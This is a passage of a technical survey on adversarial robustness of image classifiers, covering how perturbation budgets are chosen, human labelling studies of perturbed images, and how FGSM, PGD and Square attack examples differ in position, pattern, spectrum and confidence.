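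On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues tested bounds of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 but did not recommend one. RobustBench later ranked ImageNet models at 4/255. Some tests still use 16/255, such as Aldahdooh and colleagues' comparison of transformers and convolutional networks.

| Data | ε | Levels out of 255 | Used by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (panda) | 0.007 | about 1, on the network's own scale | Goodfellow and colleagues | precision of the file |
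| MNIST | 0.25 | 63.75 | Goodfellow and colleagues | digits stay legible |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | Mądry and colleagues | perceptual similarity |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 | Mądry and colleagues | perceptual similarity |
| ImageNet | 2/255 to 16/255 | 2 to 16 | Kurakin and colleagues | a range, to see the effect of ε |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 4 | RobustBench | one common value for ranking |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 12.75 | papers on query attacks | comparison with earlier query attacks |

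The last row is the most likely to mislead. Ilyas and colleagues used 0.05 for their score-based attacks in 2018, and the main tests of the Square attack and DPAttack use it too. This equals 12.75/255, more than three times the 4/255 used in white-box tests on the same dataset, although rounding limits the change in a saved image to 12 levels. The Square attack, for example, needs far more queries at the smaller bound. A reader therefore cannot treat a robust accuracy from a white-box paper and a query count from a query-attack paper as results for the same threat.

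### Whether people can see the change

Many papers call adversarial perturbations imperceptible, but few measure it. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, did so at 8/255. They attacked four models that answer questions about pictures, using PGD to change how confident each model was without changing its answer. They then compared each altered picture with the original on two standard measures. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern at the same position in both pictures, and 1 means that they are identical. LPIPS compares the internal features that a neural network computes from each picture, and 0 means no difference. Two harmless edits served as reference points:

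| Change to the picture | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Saving as a high-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255, average | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Attack at 8/255, worst value on any picture | 0.385 | 0.666 |
| Cropping two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

Measured by LPIPS, the average attack changes a picture about as much as the small crop does and about eleven times as much as the JPEG file does. SSIM is of little use for comparing the attack with the crop, which it rates as much more severe, because a crop moves every edge slightly. SSIM penalises that shift heavily, though a person would hardly notice it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that the change is small, that close inspection reveals it in a minority of pictures, and that they cannot call it invisible. The worst values in the table also show how much the effect of the same budget varies from picture to picture.

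*SORA*, a 2026 paper on fast adversarial training, uses an ε of 8/255 on five datasets but reduces it to 3/255 on TissueMNIST, a medical dataset of 28×28 greyscale images in eight classes. The smaller value is meant to keep the perturbation imperceptible and to avoid distorting an image so much that its true label changes. These are sensible reasons to reduce ε, but they don't explain the choice of 3/255 over 2/255 or 4/255. The paper also says that classes lie closer together in both of its medical datasets than in CIFAR-10, yet it keeps 8/255 for the other one, the colour dataset PathMNIST, to match earlier work.

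### Whether the picture keeps its label

A visible change does no harm to the test if people still give the picture the same label. Robust accuracy depends on that label staying the same throughout the box, because it counts any change in the model's label there as an error. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST. They looked for the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples. These are images changed within the budget so that people see a different digit but the model's answer stays the same.

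Tramèr and colleagues' search uses no model. For a given digit, it takes images of other digits from the dataset, rotates and shifts them slightly to line them up with the original, and picks the closest. The difference between the two images shows which pixels to change. The researchers made 100 examples this way for each type of bound and also made some by hand. A group of people then labelled the results, and an example counted as a success if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

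| Budget | Success rate, automated | Success rate, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A better search might find more such images, so these figures are lower bounds. At ε = 0.3, a model that agreed with people on every image would have to change its label somewhere in the box for about a quarter of the digits. The standard measure counts each of these digits as a failure, so the model's robust accuracy could be no higher than about 74%. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 88.5% under AutoAttack, which suggests that it keeps its original answer on images that people read as a different digit.

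The developers of one network proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, no change within 0.4 could alter its correct label. The network agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples made within that limit, and on only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but the network keeps its original label even when the change has turned the image into a different digit.

The argument from ink and paper helps explain how this can happen. Suppose a program turns every value above 0.5 into ink and every other value into paper. It recovers a purely black-and-white digit exactly after any perturbation smaller than 0.5. But at ε = 0.4, the attacker can fade an old stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, and a person sees both. A classifier that ignores the new stroke is robust by the usual definition, but it is wrong if the new stroke turns a 3 into an 8.

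Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the smallest change to a picture x that makes people label it differently. It varies between pictures, because a badly written 3 may already be close to an 8. Any single ε for a whole dataset is therefore too large for some pictures and smaller than necessary for others. Where ε is larger than ε*(x), adversarial training teaches the model to ignore a real change in the digit. Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this even at small ε, where models trained to resist changes below 0.1 missed real changes in the digit more often than undefended models did.

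The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about a tenth of the MNIST one, but perturbations of that size can still make images harder for people to label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their own WideResNet, which RobustBench ranks first on CIFAR-10 with 73.71% robust accuracy. The model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled those attacked images and then the originals. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images.

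Bartoldson and colleagues accepted an attacked image as valid if at least two of four people gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The 727 images that failed this test made up 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of them, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the model, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of another class. Most of the rest showed no clear object.

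If people would label the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas to the results of hundreds of training runs, relating robustness to the size of the model and to the amount and quality of its training data. According to these formulas, robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power developers use. This is very close to the human figure, but the human figure is rough. Only three people rated the images, all from the research team, and they saw the attacked version of each image before the clean one, which may have helped them label the clean one. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, not the raters.

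The share of spoilt images also depends on which network the attacker is trying to fool. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that images made against robust networks mislead people more easily than images made against ordinary ones. Changes that people can disregard are enough to fool an ordinary network, so the attack doesn't need to alter the object. The 7% figure therefore applies to one very robust model. It would probably be lower for a less robust model and might rise as models improve.

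### The distance between classes

Another way to justify a budget is to compare it with the distance between classes in the data. Suppose that any two images with different labels differ by at least 2r in some coordinate. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it stays closer to the original than to any image of another class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest image in the dataset is therefore accurate and fully robust for every ε below r.

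*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that all four image datasets it checked are separated in this way, with r well above the commonly used budgets. It concludes that accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle on such data. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) summarizes the finding as an r of three to seven times the usual ε. This ratio cannot hold for MNIST at ε = 0.3, because r would have to be at least 0.9. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so two images can differ by at most 1 in any coordinate, and r can be at most 0.5.

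This result allows a perfect score at a budget where Bartoldson and colleagues expect no more than about 90%, but it is compatible with the human studies because they concern different images. Class separation describes only the images in the dataset. The handmade digits of Tramèr and colleagues are outside MNIST, and the spoilt horses and birds are outside CIFAR-10, but people can still say what they show. The nearest-image classifier would give all of them their original labels and achieve full robust accuracy, although people would disagree with those labels. Class separation therefore shows that a high score is possible at a given ε, but not that a model should have one.

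### The ceiling at 0.5

The pixel range also sets a hard limit on useful values of ε. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, each is within 0.5 of the middle, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey by setting every coordinate to 0.5. The classifier has to give this grey picture some label, so with ten equally common classes, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10%.

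Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 but had tested the model only with FGSM. FGSM misses the grey image because it moves every pixel by the full budget, whereas making a picture grey requires changing different pixels by different amounts. A weak attack can thus miss an adversarial image that anyone could make without looking at the model.

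Most pictures lose their content well before the budget reaches 0.5. If all the values in a picture lie between 0.3 and 0.7, a budget of 0.2 is enough to turn it a uniform grey. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, says that people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3, but that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable. The standard budget of 8/255 is less than a sixth of 0.2.

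### Real attackers and earlier papers

Carlini and colleagues list three reasons for studying adversarial examples: to protect a system from an attacker, to find out how badly a model could fail in the worst case, and to compare machines with people. Each suggests a different way to choose ε. Only the last requires that people see no difference in meaning between the original and perturbed images. For a security test, the choice depends on what the attacker can change and still get what they want.

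What an attacker needs often has little to do with whether the change is visible. Someone who wants to get a forbidden photograph past an automatic filter needs viewers to recognise the content, but the photograph can look altered. Someone who wants to hide malicious software needs the program to keep working, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the size of the change may not matter at all then. A budget of 0.05 could therefore be realistic for the photograph even though the noise is visible. Papers that use 0.05 rarely justify it this way, however, and mostly take the number from earlier work.

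Reusing the ε from earlier papers lets a new defence tested at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 be compared directly with hundreds of earlier results. But developers may tune their models to that value. Kurakin and colleagues saw a direct form of this in 2016, when networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε. They therefore drew a new ε for each training image, between 0 and 16 levels, with small values more likely than large ones.

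### A curve instead of a single value

When the choice of ε is doubtful, the simplest remedy is to report robust accuracy at many values. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which compares 15 attacks on 16 defended models, argues that accuracy at a few values of ε may not show a model's overall behavior, and plots accuracy against ε. If one model keeps 60% accuracy at 4/255 and 30% at 8/255, and another keeps 50% and 40%, their curves cross, and which model is more robust depends on ε.

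Mądry and colleagues plotted their own networks' accuracy against the perturbation budget. At budgets up to the one used in training, accuracy was at least as high as at the training budget. On MNIST, it dropped sharply soon after 0.3, which a reader who saw only the accuracy at 0.3 would not suspect.

A curve also shows whether the attack works, because some shapes are impossible for a true worst case. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks:

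- Accuracy should never rise as ε grows, because the larger box contains the smaller one.
- At a large budget, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. At 0.5 the grey picture guarantees this.
- With no bound at all, accuracy should reach zero, because the attacker can replace the picture with one of another class. If it doesn't, the attack or its code is faulty.

The one-step targeted version of FGSM fails the first check on ImageNet, where accuracy rose slightly as the bound grew from 8 to 16 levels. *SORA* reports a more extreme example, in which a network trained on FGSM examples at 8/255 did well against FGSM at 6/255 but badly at 2/255. Someone who tested it only near the training budget would have thought it robust. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, which accompanies the catastrophic overfitting that one-step training can cause.

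It is safer to run the attack separately at each budget first, and to combine the results only after the accuracy curve has passed the checks. Combining them means carrying each successful image over from a smaller budget to the larger ones, which gives a better estimate of the worst case. However, it also prevents the curve from ever rising, and so hides a sign that the attack is weak.

### The smallest perturbation for each picture

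With an attack such as PGD, every point on the curve needs a separate run. A minimum-perturbation attack instead looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each picture, and the sizes of these changes give the entire curve. Suppose it finds changes of 1, 3, 5, 9 and 20 levels for five pictures. At a budget of 4 levels, the attack fools the model on the first two pictures, so accuracy is 60%. At 8 levels it is 40%, and at 16 it is 20%.

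An evaluator can also use a fixed-budget attack to find the smallest perturbation that works, by binary search. The evaluator runs PGD with a budget of 128 levels, then 64 if it succeeded or 192 if it failed, and keeps halving the interval. Eight runs are enough to find the smallest whole level at which the attack works, as long as it also works at every larger budget.

Without a bound, an attack should always succeed, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead of the success rate. In the example, the median is 5 levels, which is where the accuracy curve crosses 50%. The mean is 7.6 because the one picture at 20 raises it. Like robust accuracy, these distances are upper bounds, since a better attack might find a smaller change. The data can also show that a claimed distance is too large. For MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar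 image with another label is less than 9, so a claimed median of 9 or more must be wrong.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) uses the median distance as its main measure for most norms. For L-infinity it reports accuracy instead, at an ε chosen separately for each model so that the best attack reduces accuracy to about 50%. This is a good way to compare attacks, because their differences are clearest at an intermediate ε; all of them succeed when ε is very large and fail when it is very small. The resulting accuracies can't be used to rank models, because ε differs between them.

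Fixed budgets persist partly because they suit other tasks better. A query attack at a fixed ε can stop at the first wrong label, which gives a clear count of queries. Ordinary adversarial training also needs a budget, although it need not be the same for every picture. *SORA* cites work by Ding and colleagues, who set ε for each training example according to its distance from the decision boundary. This partly addresses the point by Tramèr and colleagues that some pictures can withstand more change than others, but the distance to a model's boundary is not the same as the distance at which people change their minds about what a picture shows.

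### Whether the box is the right test

Critics of L-infinity bounds object to the shape of the permitted set as well as its size. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes the coordinates along a sharp edge between black and white by 1.0, which is far above every standard limit, though a person sees the same picture. Yet the box of radius 0.4 around an MNIST digit usually contains an image of another digit.

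Other norms have the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues replace the bird in an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, and the result is at an L2 distance of 19 from the original. Random noise of the same L2 norm leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. They also prove that constructing a distance measure without this weakness is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. If a measure always placed two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

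Carlini and colleagues accept that the bound is very limited and does not match real threats well. They defend it because a claim that a model resists changes of up to 8/255 is precise enough to refute, unlike a claim that it resists "small changes" in general. They add that a model which fails against bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, who has more freedom. In this view, any robust model should pass the test, but passing it proves little about other kinds of change, such as rotation.

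The reply works only if the correct label is the same for every image in the box. Where it isn't, a model can pass the test by ignoring what the picture shows, as Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST. A bound of 0.3 is doubtful for that dataset, and 0.4 is clearly too large. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the test is still informative because the best models score well below the estimated ceiling of about 90%, but 100% is not a sensible goal. ImageNet at 4/255 is less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues expect that some perturbed images there no longer match their labels either, but they did not measure how many.

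They propose to keep the bound and remove the images that attacks can make invalid. Without the 727 invalid images, their model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. However, the raters judged images made against one network. An attack on another network would produce different images and might make different ones invalid, so people would have to check the list again for each new model.

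## Where each attack's examples lie: position, pattern and confidence

FGSM, PGD and the Square attack can fool the same network on the same picture, within the same L-infinity box, and still produce three very different images. Robust accuracy doesn't capture these differences because it depends only on whether the label changed. They matter to anyone who trains a model or detector on the images, because the training covers only the part of the box where the attack's examples lie.

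An attack's distribution is the set of images it produces, and how often it produces each, when someone runs it on a given collection of inputs. For a picture x with label y, the result is

x′ = A(x, y, f, ε, r)

where f is the target model and r stands for all the attack's random draws. Picking x from the inputs and r at random gives one image from the distribution. The stopping rule is part of A, so PGD that stops at the first wrong label has a different distribution from PGD that always takes every step. Discarding failed attempts, as many researchers do, changes the distribution again.

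Some differences between the three attacks follow from the algorithms alone:

| Property | FGSM | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, before clipping to the pixel range | corner | anywhere in the box | corner |
| Results for one picture and one model | one | one per random start | one per sequence of random draws |
| Pattern | signs of one gradient | accumulated signs of many gradients | stripes and squares of constant colour |
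| When it stops | after one step | after a fixed number of steps, or earlier in some code | at the first wrong label or the query limit |

How large the differences are in practice is a matter for measurement.

### Corners and the inside of the box

A perturbation at a corner has an L2 length of ε√d, the longest that the box allows. Dividing a perturbation's L2 length by its largest entry therefore shows how close it is to a corner. For a CIFAR-10 image, this ratio is √3,072, or 55.4, at a corner. In *Not So Robust after All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024) measured the ratio for successful perturbations at ε = 0.03 on an ordinary ResNet-50. It ranged from 41.9 to 55.4 for FGSM and from 43.6 to 55.4 for PGD.

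FGSM falls short of 55.4 only where the pixel range cuts off a change or the gradient is exactly zero. The ratio drops to 41.9 if 43% of the coordinates cannot move. PGD can fall short for the same reasons or because it ends inside the box, and the two extremes are not enough to tell which reason applies. The two ranges also cover different sets of images, because FGSM fooled the network on 36% of the images and PGD on 96%.

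A histogram in *Uncovering Distortion Differences* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows the values in a PGD perturbation as separate bars, with many coordinates at the limit of 0.03. The bars are separate because PGD's step size is fixed. If PGD starts at the original picture and takes steps of ε/4, for example, each coordinate can take only nine values between −ε and +ε. HopSkipJump has no fixed step, and its values form a smooth bell shape within the same limit.

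The pixel range matters most for MNIST, where the background is black. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) measured perturbations on 1,000 digits after clipping. At ε = 8/255, FGSM perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.67, compared with 0.88 for a full corner. Their absolute changes summed to 14.27 on average, as if about 455 of the 784 pixels had changed by the full ε and the rest by nothing. The Square attack's perturbations should also be shortened by clipping, since half of its random signs would darken pixels that are already black, but the paper tested only one-step attacks.

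Their measurements also show that perturbations with the same L-infinity norm can differ greatly in L2 length and in how much they lower accuracy. They compared FGSM with the variant that keeps the relative sizes of the slopes and scales the steepest one to ε. At 8/255, the variant's perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.16, a quarter of FGSM's. Under the same nominal bound, FGSM lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23.2 percentage points and the variant lowered it by 5.5.

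### The length of FGSM with a random start

A random start takes FGSM away from the corners. Each coordinate begins at a random value η between −ε and +ε, moves by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and returns to the limit if it has passed it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, prove a bound on the expected length of the result:

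E‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) ), for α between 0 and 2ε

The expression under the second root is the average squared change of one coordinate. Consider a coordinate that moves up, and treat the direction as unrelated to where that coordinate started. If η is above ε − α, which has probability α/(2ε), the coordinate reaches the limit and its squared change is ε². Otherwise it ends somewhere between α − ε and ε, with every value equally likely. Together the two cases give

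αε/2 + ( ε³ − (α − ε)³ )/(6ε) = ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

A coordinate that moves down gives the same result by symmetry. Summing this result over all d coordinates and taking the square root gives the bound, because an average length is at most the root of the average squared length.

The usual step size for this attack is 1.25ε. The three terms are then 0.333ε², 0.781ε² and −0.326ε², which add up to 0.789ε², and the square root is 0.888ε. At ε = 8/255 this gives a length of 7.1/255 · √d, which agrees with the paper's figure of about 7/255 · √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation's average L2 length is at most 1.54, compared with 1.74 for plain FGSM. About 62.5% of the coordinates reach the limit, and the others have magnitudes between 0.25ε and ε. The bound is calculated without clipping to the pixel range, which can shorten the perturbation further.

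At a step size of zero, the bound on the average length is 0.58ε√d, the length of a random perturbation in the box. At a step size of 2ε, every coordinate reaches the limit, so the result is a corner again. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion simulated 1,000 random starts, the average length came closer to the bound as the number of dimensions grew.

PGD examples seem to be just as useful for training when they lie at a corner of the box instead of inside it. In one experiment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved every PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. The resulting CIFAR-10 networks had 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. FGSM and PGD therefore differ mainly in which corner they approach.

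### One result or many

FGSM returns the same image for a given picture, model and budget, unless the model is random. Changing the budget rescales the perturbation but keeps its signs, so all the FGSM images of one picture lie on a straight line until pixels reach the limits of their range. In measurements by Ismalej and colleagues, raising the budget ε from 2/255 to 32/255 made the average perturbation 15.6 times as long, slightly less than the factor of 16 expected from a straight line.

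PGD can reach many different images from different random starts. Mądry and colleagues compared all pairs of end points for the same picture and found angles close to 90° between them. Chance would produce such angles in thousands of dimensions. Two random sign patterns for a CIFAR-10 picture, for example, are typically within about one degree of perpendicular. The end points may still share a weak common direction. If two perturbations each have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the gradient and are otherwise unrelated, the angle between them is about 88°.

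FGSM's perturbation has the largest possible inner product with the gradient at the original picture, but PGD's can be only weakly correlated with that gradient. Mądry and colleagues even found adversarial perturbations whose inner product with it was negative, so a linear approximation would predict a fall in the loss. The correlation also declined as the perturbations grew. Yet the PGD end points are not isolated, because the loss stays well above its value at a random point in the box all along the straight line between two of them.

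The Square attack can also produce many different results from the same picture. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the starting stripes alone have 2^96 versions, because each of the 32 columns gets a random sign in each of the three colour channels. The position and colour of each square add more. Different random choices can therefore lead to different adversarial images or to none, which is why restarts helped so much against the k-Winners-Take-All defence. Results averaged over many pictures vary much less between runs.

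### Noise, stripes and blocks

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) runs FGSM, PGD and Square at a budget of 8/255 and remarks that some attacks leave noise while others leave a more structured signal. The difference comes from how the algorithms work. FGSM copies the signs of the gradient, which vary from pixel to pixel and follow the contents of the picture. PGD combines the gradient signs from many steps. The Square attack chooses its shapes without using the picture's contents, and uses the model's scores only to decide which shapes to keep.

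In the study by Wang and colleagues, enlarged perturbations show cluttered patterns for PGD and vertical stripes overlaid with squares for the Square attack. When the search takes many queries, the squares can cover almost all of the stripes. The Square attack's perturbations therefore range from nearly pure stripes on easy images to dense layers of squares on hard ones.

A lower budget changes this mixture of stripes and squares, whereas it only makes FGSM's pattern fainter. On an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet, Square's median number of queries was 11 at ε = 0.05, so at least half of the successful images consist of the stripes and no more than ten squares. At ε = 4/255 the median was 213, which allows many more squares, most of them smaller.

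### Frequency spectra

A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of similar colour, and the highest frequency alternates from one pixel to the next. The power spectrum shows how much of the picture's energy (the sum of its squared values) is at each frequency. Before clipping to the pixel range, FGSM and Square perturbations have the same total energy, ε²d, because both are corners of the L-infinity ball, where each of the d values changes by exactly ε. Their power spectra can therefore differ only in how that energy is spread over the frequencies.

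The shapes used in the Square attack partly determine the frequencies it adds to an image. Its vertical stripes do not change from top to bottom, so all their energy lies at horizontal frequencies. Because the columns have independent signs, that energy is spread evenly, on average, from the lowest frequency to the highest. A square with sides of h pixels has most of its energy below 1/h cycles per pixel in each direction. This limit is 0.02 for a square 50 pixels wide and 0.33 for one 3 pixels wide, compared with a maximum frequency of 0.5. As the squares shrink during the attack, they go from adding mostly low frequencies to adding a much wider range.

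The spectrum of a gradient attack's perturbations depends on the network under attack. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) averaged the spectra of FGSM perturbations and found most of the energy at the frequencies to which the network was most sensitive. Contrary to a common belief, these were not necessarily high frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) found the same match for PGD. Training models to rely on middle frequencies moved PGD's perturbations to those frequencies too. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) averaged 20-step PGD perturbations over 2,000 test images at ε = 8/255 and found that their spectra differed clearly between ordinary and robust models.

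A perturbation's spectrum shows which frequencies an attack used, but adversarial examples may also exist at other frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted PGD to one frequency band at a time in tests on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. At 8/255, the attack succeeded on 79.0% of 400 samples with low frequencies only, 82.3% with high frequencies only and 81.3% without a restriction. The spectrum also depends on the space in which the attack searches. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the compressed description used by an image generator, and its perturbations have more of their energy at low frequencies than those of gradient attacks on pixels.

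The closest comparison involving Square is in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021), which averaged the perturbations of Auto-PGD and Square over 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures each. The averages showed no obvious clues in the pixels, but the spectra showed systematic changes for both attacks. The study did not include FGSM, and none of the other spectral studies measured Square. Combining results across these studies to compare FGSM with Square would mix different networks, datasets and budgets, and the network alone can change a gradient attack's spectrum.

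### How the stopping rule affects confidence

The Square attack stops as soon as the margin becomes negative. The margin was still zero or positive before the last square, so the final image can be no further past the decision boundary than that square moved it. On a 224×224 colour picture, a square 3 pixels wide changes at most 27 of the 150,528 coordinates, so an attack that succeeds late, with a square this small, usually ends very close to the boundary. A square 50 pixels wide changes up to 7,500 coordinates and can move the image further past it. If the starting stripes already fool the model, the stopping rule doesn't limit how far past the boundary the image is.

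When PGD takes all its steps, it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it usually moves deeper into the wrong class. The model's confidence in the wrong label therefore depends partly on whether the software is set to stop PGD at the first wrong label. FGSM takes only one step, so it may land just past the boundary or far beyond it, as it did in the early MNIST tests.

The gap between PGD and FGSM also depends on the model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and found that, until training collapsed, PGD's average loss was never more than 5% above FGSM's. Extra steps do not raise the loss much when it is nearly linear within the box.

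Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, measured confidence indirectly, by covering parts of each picture. They slid a small dark mask across it, classified every masked version, and computed the entropy of the class probabilities:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches log₂ 10, or 3.32, when ten classes share it equally. Averaging the entropy over all mask positions gives a score for the whole picture. A confidently classified picture normally scores low because hiding a small part of it changes the probabilities little. A picture near a decision boundary should score higher because a small change can shift them a lot.

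Li and colleagues compared 1,800 clean CIFAR-10 pictures with 200 adversarial examples from each of nine attacks. The scores for the basic iterative method, PGD and Auto-PGD resembled those of clean pictures more than FGSM's did. With a 7×7 mask, the score separated adversarial from clean pictures with these accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 90.0% |
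| FGSM | 85.5% |
| PGD | 76.0% |
| Auto-PGD | 75.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 62.5% |

The order fits the argument about stopping rules. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the label and ends near the boundary, while the iterative attacks can continue beyond it. But the attacks also differ in pattern and size, and Li and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each attack, so the stopping rule may not fully explain the order. They did not test Square, but its examples would probably score closer to DeepFool's than to PGD's, at least on pictures that need many queries.

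### When Square gets only the leftovers

The distribution of an attack's examples also depends on which pictures the attack receives. Lorenz and colleagues explain that in AutoAttack's individual mode, each of its four attacks runs on every picture. In the standard mode, Square runs last and receives only the pictures on which the other three failed.

On an ordinary network, AutoAttack's gradient attacks leave almost no images for Square to attack, so the resulting set of adversarial images contains few made by Square, if any. Square alone fooled the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues on 10.0% of the test images, but after the gradient attacks it could have fooled the network on at most a further 2.1%.

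In a standard AutoAttack run, Square attacks only the pictures on which three gradient attacks failed, either because the gradient was misleading or because adversarial examples were hard to find. Square probably needs more queries for these pictures, which would produce more small squares and fewer visible stripes. A study that takes its Square examples from such a run therefore shows how Square behaves on unusual pictures, not on a random sample of those it can change.

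The number of images on which Square succeeds after the gradient attacks fail is a useful warning sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added a message to AutoAttack that appears when Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the gradient attacks' result.

Keeping only successful images creates a similar problem. If FGSM fools a model on a third of the pictures and PGD on nearly all of them, the FGSM set contains mostly easy pictures. A difference between the two sets may come from the pictures rather than the attacks. Wang and colleagues avoided this by keeping only pictures on which every attack succeeded. This let them compare the attacks on the same pictures, but their results give little information about pictures that are hard to attack.

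### Recognising the attack from the image

If attacks leave different patterns, a classifier should be able to tell which attack made an image. Wang and colleagues trained one to distinguish PGD, Square and HopSkipJump, each at an L-infinity budget of 0.03. The classifier reached high accuracy from the altered images alone, on both CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. When they replaced PGD with AutoAttack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.40%, compared with 33% for guessing. They counted AutoAttack as a gradient attack even though it includes Square, but this choice makes little difference against an ordinary network.

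Accuracy was lower on a harder version of the task. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021), Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues used PGD and four other attacks, with several budgets and four network architectures, and included clean pictures as a sixth class. Given only the CIFAR-10 image, their classifier was right 57.5% of the time. It recognised 73.5% of the PGD images but only 12.0% of the clean ones. When it was also given the true perturbation, its overall accuracy rose to 94.2%.

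A defender lacks the original picture and so cannot compute the true perturbation. Souri and colleagues therefore trained a network to reconstruct the original and subtracted the reconstruction from the altered image. With this estimate, accuracy was again 94.2% on CIFAR-10, but on the reduced ImageNet it was 85.5%, compared with 95.7% for the true perturbation. The altered image evidently contains the information, but the picture's own content makes it hard to extract. Wang and colleagues had an easier task because they used only one target network per dataset and three very different attacks.

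The images can also reveal the attack's settings and the model it targeted. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) identified the attack and the network architecture behind a perturbation, and sometimes the attack's settings. *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning* (2023) trained one model to recognise the attack, the target model and the settings together, which worked better than treating them as separate tasks.

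None of these studies reports how well a classifier can tell FGSM from Square. The task should be easy when the original picture is available, since a perturbation made of stripes and uniform squares looks nothing like the signs of a gradient. The accuracy is unknown when only the altered image is available. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has suitable data, with FGSM and Square examples at 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 made against 135 networks, but uses it to infer the target's architecture, filter size, activation function and share of removed weights. Square examples should reveal less about these properties than FGSM examples do, because Square uses the target's scores only to choose among random shapes, while FGSM takes its pattern directly from the target's gradient.

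## What models and detectors trained on one attack learn about others

FGSM gives a single image for each picture, so a network trained on FGSM examples gets only one point of each L-infinity box at a time. It can learn to classify that point correctly and still be wrong a short distance away. Training on PGD examples carries over to other attacks much better. Mądry and colleagues trained their public CIFAR-10 network on PGD alone, and it still kept 53.1% accuracy under the Square attack, more than under Auto-PGD. Similarly, a detector, which tries to tell altered pictures from clean ones, may learn something that all adversarial examples share, or only the pattern of the attack in its training set.

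### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network for ImageNet on batches of 32 pictures, replacing 16 in each batch with FGSM examples. After this training, the attack raised the network's accuracy, from 76.6% on unaltered pictures to 86.2% on FGSM examples at ε = 2 levels out of 255 and 88.7% at ε = 8.

The cause is called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so its pattern carries information about that label. In a linear classifier with two classes, for example, whatever raises the loss for one class lowers it for the other. FGSM therefore adds a fixed pattern to every picture of the first class and the negative of that pattern to every picture of the second, and recognising the pattern is enough to know the label. A deep network's gradient changes from picture to picture, but the pattern from a single step seems regular enough for a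 network to learn a similar shortcut.

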